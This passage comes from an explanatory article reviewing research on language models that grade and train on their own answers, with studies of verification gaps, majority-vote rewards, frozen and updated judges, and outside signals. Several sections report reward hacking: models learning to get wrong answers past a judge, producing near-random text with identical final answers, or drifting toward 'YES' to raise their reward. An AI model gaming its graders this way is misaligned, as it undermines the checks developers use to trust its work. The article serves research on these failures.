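The two self-graded updates added the other 3.0 points. They contained no new judging examples, so this is the kind of gain that joint improvement predicts. But a rise this small could be due to chance, because the test set had 541 examples with about 2.85 ranked answers per prompt, which gives roughly 500 pairs and a standard error of about 1.8 points for each percentage. A second measure, the rank correlation with people, also rose, from 0.28 to 0.35. Changing the judging prompt had a much larger effect.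 With a different five-point scale, the agreement of the model trained only on human-written answers was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

People had also written all the answers in the judging test, so the test measured how well the model judged other writers, as the studies across many models did, not how well it ranked four samples of its own. Win rate and agreement have a correlation of 0.998 across the three rounds, but any two steadily rising quantities would have a similarly high correlation.

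### What a model gains by filtering its own answers

The generation-verification gap measures more directly what a model could learn from its own grades. It is the gain in answer quality from filtering or reweighting a model's answers by its own verdicts. *Mind the Gap* defines it for any writer f and judge g. Let J(f) be the average quality of f's answers, and let w be a function that turns the judge's score for an answer into a weight. The reweighted writer gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to f(y | x) × w(score of y by g). Then:

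gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

In self-grading, f and g are the same model. If the weight is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the gap is the gain from discarding rejected answers. The reweighting happens separately for each prompt, so the gap is zero for a judge whose grades depend only on how easy the prompt is.

A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so the paper also defines a relative gap, which divides each prompt's gain by the largest possible gain. If filtering raises accuracy on a prompt from 60% to 73%, the gap is 13 points and the relative gap is 13/40, or about a third.

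Across models, the relative gap on school mathematics grew with the computing power used in initial training, at least when the judge reasoned before giving a score. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models had a gap of zero or below with nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. When one model judged another, the gap was larger for stronger judges and smaller for stronger writers.

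The gain from filtering depended as much on the task as on the model. On trivia questions, Qwen2 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered 14% to 41% correctly, but none gained even one point from filtering. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% and gained 17 points, while the 7-billion-parameter model solved 2% and gained nothing.

Those are all differences between models or tasks. To follow single models, the researchers put four sizes of Qwen1.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, through repeated rounds of filtering and training on school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. So bigger models start with a larger gap, but a model's gap shrinks as it trains on its own verdicts. Anyone using the trend across models to predict how one model changes in training would have expected its gap to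 grow.

The gap can vanish without the judge getting worse. The model in the earlier example accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so training on the accepted answers raises its accuracy from 60% to 73%. If it made independent grading errors at the same rates in each later round, accuracy would rise to 83% and then 90%. But if it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round it produces only answers that it accepts. The gap is then zero, accuracy stays at 73%, and the model keeps making the mistakes it accepted. Real training falls somewhere between these two cases, and saturation after two or three rounds suggests that many of the errors repeat.

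*Mind the Gap* also found that, over successive rounds, the models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, so some rare correct answers had disappeared. The paper suggests that the models couldn't recognise these answers and settled on wrong ones instead. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also improved more in the first round than filtering could explain, because training had taught them to put the answer in the required format. A rise in test scores can therefore overstate what a model learned from its own grades.

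### Two verdicts from one model

A model trained with DPO contains a second judge. The method implies a score for every answer, based on how much more probable training has made it than it was under the reference model:

implied score = β × log(probability now / probability under the reference model)

Here β is a constant, and a term that depends only on the prompt cancels when we compare two answers. If the model's writing and judging improve together, this implied score should increasingly agree with its written verdicts.

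*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Mistral 7B over three rounds of Yuan and colleagues' procedure.

| Round | Disagreement on pairs already used in training | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

On the pairs already used in training, the implied score mostly repeats the labels given by the previous round's model, so the new model's written verdicts contradicted its predecessor's on about half the pairs. Two judges who make independent errors and are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂ disagree on a share q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁) of pairs. That share is 32% when both are right 80% of the time, and it reaches 50% only if at least one of them is guessing. In this small model, the written grades therefore seem to have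 carried very little stable information.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy penalises disagreement between the two signals during training and runs DPO only on pairs where they agree. It also averages verdicts over four judging prompts and corrects for length. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval improved by 14%, and judging also improved. Filtering by agreement helps when errors are mostly noise, but it can't remove an error that both signals share, such as the claim that the sky reflects the sea.

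### A frozen copy as judge

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on verdicts from a frozen copy of itself. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (7 × 3) − 2. Checking such an answer is much easier than finding it.

The experiment tested four judging prompts. With three of them, the model in training learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and the score it gave itself drifted away from its real score. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the model improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked its answers. This is a success for self-grading, but on a task where the judge needs little more than arithmetic.

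They then had the model write its own practice problems in integral calculus, solve them and judge the solutions. Its score on a university integration contest rose by eight points to 43%, then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues attribute the plateau to the frozen judge. On an easier set of integrals, the share of wrong answers that the frozen judge accepted gradually rose during training. Since the judge's parameters hadn't changed, the wrong answers must have become harder to catch.

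In another run, GPT-4o judged a version of Qwen trained to reason at length. GPT-4o scored 42% on the contest and the Qwen model scored 50%, but training on GPT-4o's grades raised the Qwen model's score to 67%. A judge can evidently help improve a model that already solves problems better than it does, when checking is easier than solving. How well a model ranks at producing answers therefore isn't a reliable guide to how useful it is as a judge in training.

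### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also grade itself without writing a verdict. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B by having it answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarding the answers that matched the most common one. With each of three training sets, accuracy on separate test problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. With two of the sets, that peak matched what training on the correct answers achieved.

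On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept improving the model. The reward the model gave itself jumped when accuracy fell. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem, which guarantees that its answers agree.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. Developers can stop training early, and correct answers to 1% of the problems were enough to decide when. They can train only on the easiest third of the problems. Or they can take the majority votes once, from the original model, and use those labels throughout. The fixed labels also test whether majority-vote grading improves along with the model. If the model's votes had become more accurate as it learned, fresh votes should have trained it better than old ones. The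 two performed about equally well until training on fresh votes led to collapse.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, explain what happens on a single problem. Suppose the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, then in the simplest version of their model:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (pᵢ − sum of all squared probabilities)

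Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Only the most common answer has a probability above 0.38, so training makes it more likely and the other two less likely. The model ends up giving whichever answer was most common at the start.

Developers often add a bonus for rare answers to keep a model exploring. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can keep the right answer among the samples but can't make it overtake a more common wrong answer. In their experiment on competition mathematics, such a bonus prevented collapse. The model became more likely to get a problem right at least once in 32 attempts, but less likely to get it right on a single attempt.

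A judge that writes a verdict can in principle favour a rare answer because the reasoning behind it is sound, which a majority vote can't do. But if the judge just solves the problem again and compares results, it is in effect casting another vote.

### A theorem about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee for repeated self-rewarding training. In its theoretical setup, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it, and no judge reads the answer.

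Their central quantity, the policy condition number, measures hesitancy. If y* is the model's most probable answer to prompt x, then:

κ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of y*)

A model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the rest has κ = (2 + 10)/2 = 6. A fully confident model has κ = 1.

The proof starts with a single round of training. Fu and colleagues show that, in the hardest cases, one update on n sampled pairs leaves at least about a √(κ₀ × log|Π| / n) share of prompts where the top answer has a probability of one half or less. Here κ₀ is the starting value of κ, and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. A model that starts with low confidence in its top answers therefore needs a lot of data to make this share small.

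Next they bound the failure rate after any round by an expression that grows with the square root of κ in the round before. A low failure rate means a confident model, which in turn means a low κ for the next round. Linking the rounds in this way, they find that κ approaches a fixed level U:

κ after T rounds ≤ U + qᵀ(κ₀ − U), where q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc))

The constant c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. Putting this back into the bound for the final round gives the main theorem. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most:

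1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The second term in the brackets represents the starting model's influence. Because this term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, Fu and colleagues conclude that more rounds make up for a poor starting model.

The bound supports that less than it seems to. By definition, c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ is at most 1/c and the second term never exceeds the first. Even unlimited rounds would therefore at most halve the bracket.

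More importantly for self-grading, the theorem concerns a model's confidence in its own most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. The ideal update raises every answer's probability to a power greater than one and rescales. Suppose a model is asked why the sky is blue, and it answers that the sky reflects the sea 70% of the time and explains scattering 30% of the time. If the power is 2, the wrong answer's probability rises to 84% after one round and 97% after two. This qualifies as success under the theorem. If the most likely answer is usually right, growing confidence raises accuracy, which probably explains much of the early gain from majority voting. But the theorem supports neither own-answer discrimination nor joint improvement.

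### Judging and writing at successive checkpoints

The most direct test of whether writing and grading improve together tracks both skills through one training run. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model whose writing task is a form of judging. The model checks an answer against a list of criteria and explains its verdicts. A copy of the model scores that explanation from 0 to 4, and this score is the only reward. The copy receives the new parameters after every step, so both roles change together.

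The table shows results for Qwen3.5 9B before training, at around step 130 and at the end, step 200.

| Test of the model's verdicts | Before | Around step 130 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria, used to monitor training | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria, same kind of task | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical conversations | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
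| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Training on the model's own scores improved its verdicts on every test until about step 130, when the scores were also closest to human-verified ones. After that, accuracy on the difficult criteria kept rising, but the model's scores for its own work became less accurate and most of the other results fell. Developers would most naturally watch accuracy on the difficult criteria, which did not reveal this decline. With the larger Qwen3.6 27B, the decline after the best checkpoint was slight.

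Updating the grading copy helped for a while. With a frozen copy, accuracy on the difficult criteria peaked at 62.7%. The format of the grades also mattered. When both roles answered YES or NO, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but accuracy stayed at 73%. Training had made the model more likely to say YES, including when it graded, which raised the reward. Switching the grader to a numerical score fixed most of the problem.

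*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) kept improvement going for longer. One copy of a Qwen3 model sets tasks, another answers them, and a separate reward model grades the answers. With the 4-billion-parameter version, the average score over ten rounds rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on checkable tasks and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. When the reward model stayed frozen, progress stalled after about three rounds, and the scores ended at 52.7 and 16.4.

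The judge in J-Zero learns from pairs in which one answer should be better because of how the system produced it, not from its own scores. In one kind of pair, an answer from the model trained to answer is compared with one from the model trained only to set tasks. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is compared with one written in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check these assumptions. It picked the supposedly better answer in 88% of the first kind of pair at the start and about 66% later. For the second kind, it did so in only 21% of pairs in the first round but 70% to 80% in later ones. The experiment is good evidence that a judge has to keep up with the model it grades, but not that it does so without separate training, because this judge had its own parameters and training.

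This helps explain some seemingly conflicting results. In Zhu and colleagues' safety experiment, a judge that changed with the model did far more damage than a frozen one, but in RecurSE and J-Zero the changing judge did better. Zhu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the first grades, so each update passed errors on to the judge. J-Zero's judge received new information in every round, and RecurSE's grader was accurate enough to be useful from the start.

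Ordinary training can also improve a model's answers without improving its grading. After Davidson and colleagues taught models a new fact to replace an outdated one, some models still accepted the outdated fact. Those models had become better at answering the question but worse at judging answers to it. Among the game-playing models in *S3Gym*, the correlation between grading accuracy and later improvement was −0.23.

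### Outside signals in self-grading systems

Every successful system described here used some information that didn't come from the model's own grades.

| Study | Source of the grades | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The current model | Judging examples that agreed with human rankings; Claude 2 helped choose when to stop |
| Simonds and colleagues | A frozen copy | A program that exposed which judging prompts failed |
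| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote | A few correct answers, to choose when to stop |
| Liu and colleagues (*RecurSE*) | An updated copy | 100 human-checked prompts, to choose when to stop |
| Chu and colleagues | A separate, updated judge | An existing reward model as the starting point; benchmark scores, to choose when to stop |

In four of the five, the outside signal helped determine when to stop training. This takes much less work than labelling the training data, but it limits the damage from bad grades without improving the grades. It also works only if the test resembles what the developers care about, as the misleading rise on RecurSE's difficult criteria shows.

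Other systems keep part of the grading outside the model's control. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that self-rewarding methods often collapse when the current model produces the reward from a single view of the data, and it stabilises training by separating the reward from the current model. *EvoLM* (2026) trains one model to write grading criteria and another to answer, while a fixed judge applies the criteria. The model that writes the criteria is rewarded when they help the judge rank pairs of answers correctly. Kimi K2 keeps correcting the judge during training with checkable tasks, and DeepSeek-V4 does so with human annotations.

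The gains are real even though such signals are needed. Llama 2 70B doubled its win rate with no human grades for its new answers, and Qwen2.5 7B learned Countdown as well from its own verdicts as from a program's. Liu and colleagues also used their improved judge to label answers for training Qwen3.6 27B, which raised that model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 80.9% to 81.5%. Labels from the untrained judge lowered it to 79.0%. These results are direct evidence about these models on these tasks, and they would hold even if writing and judging were uncorrelated across models. But they don't necessarily apply to other models. Much the same procedure that worked for Llama 2 70B gave Mistral 7B two sets of grades that disagreed on half the pairs.
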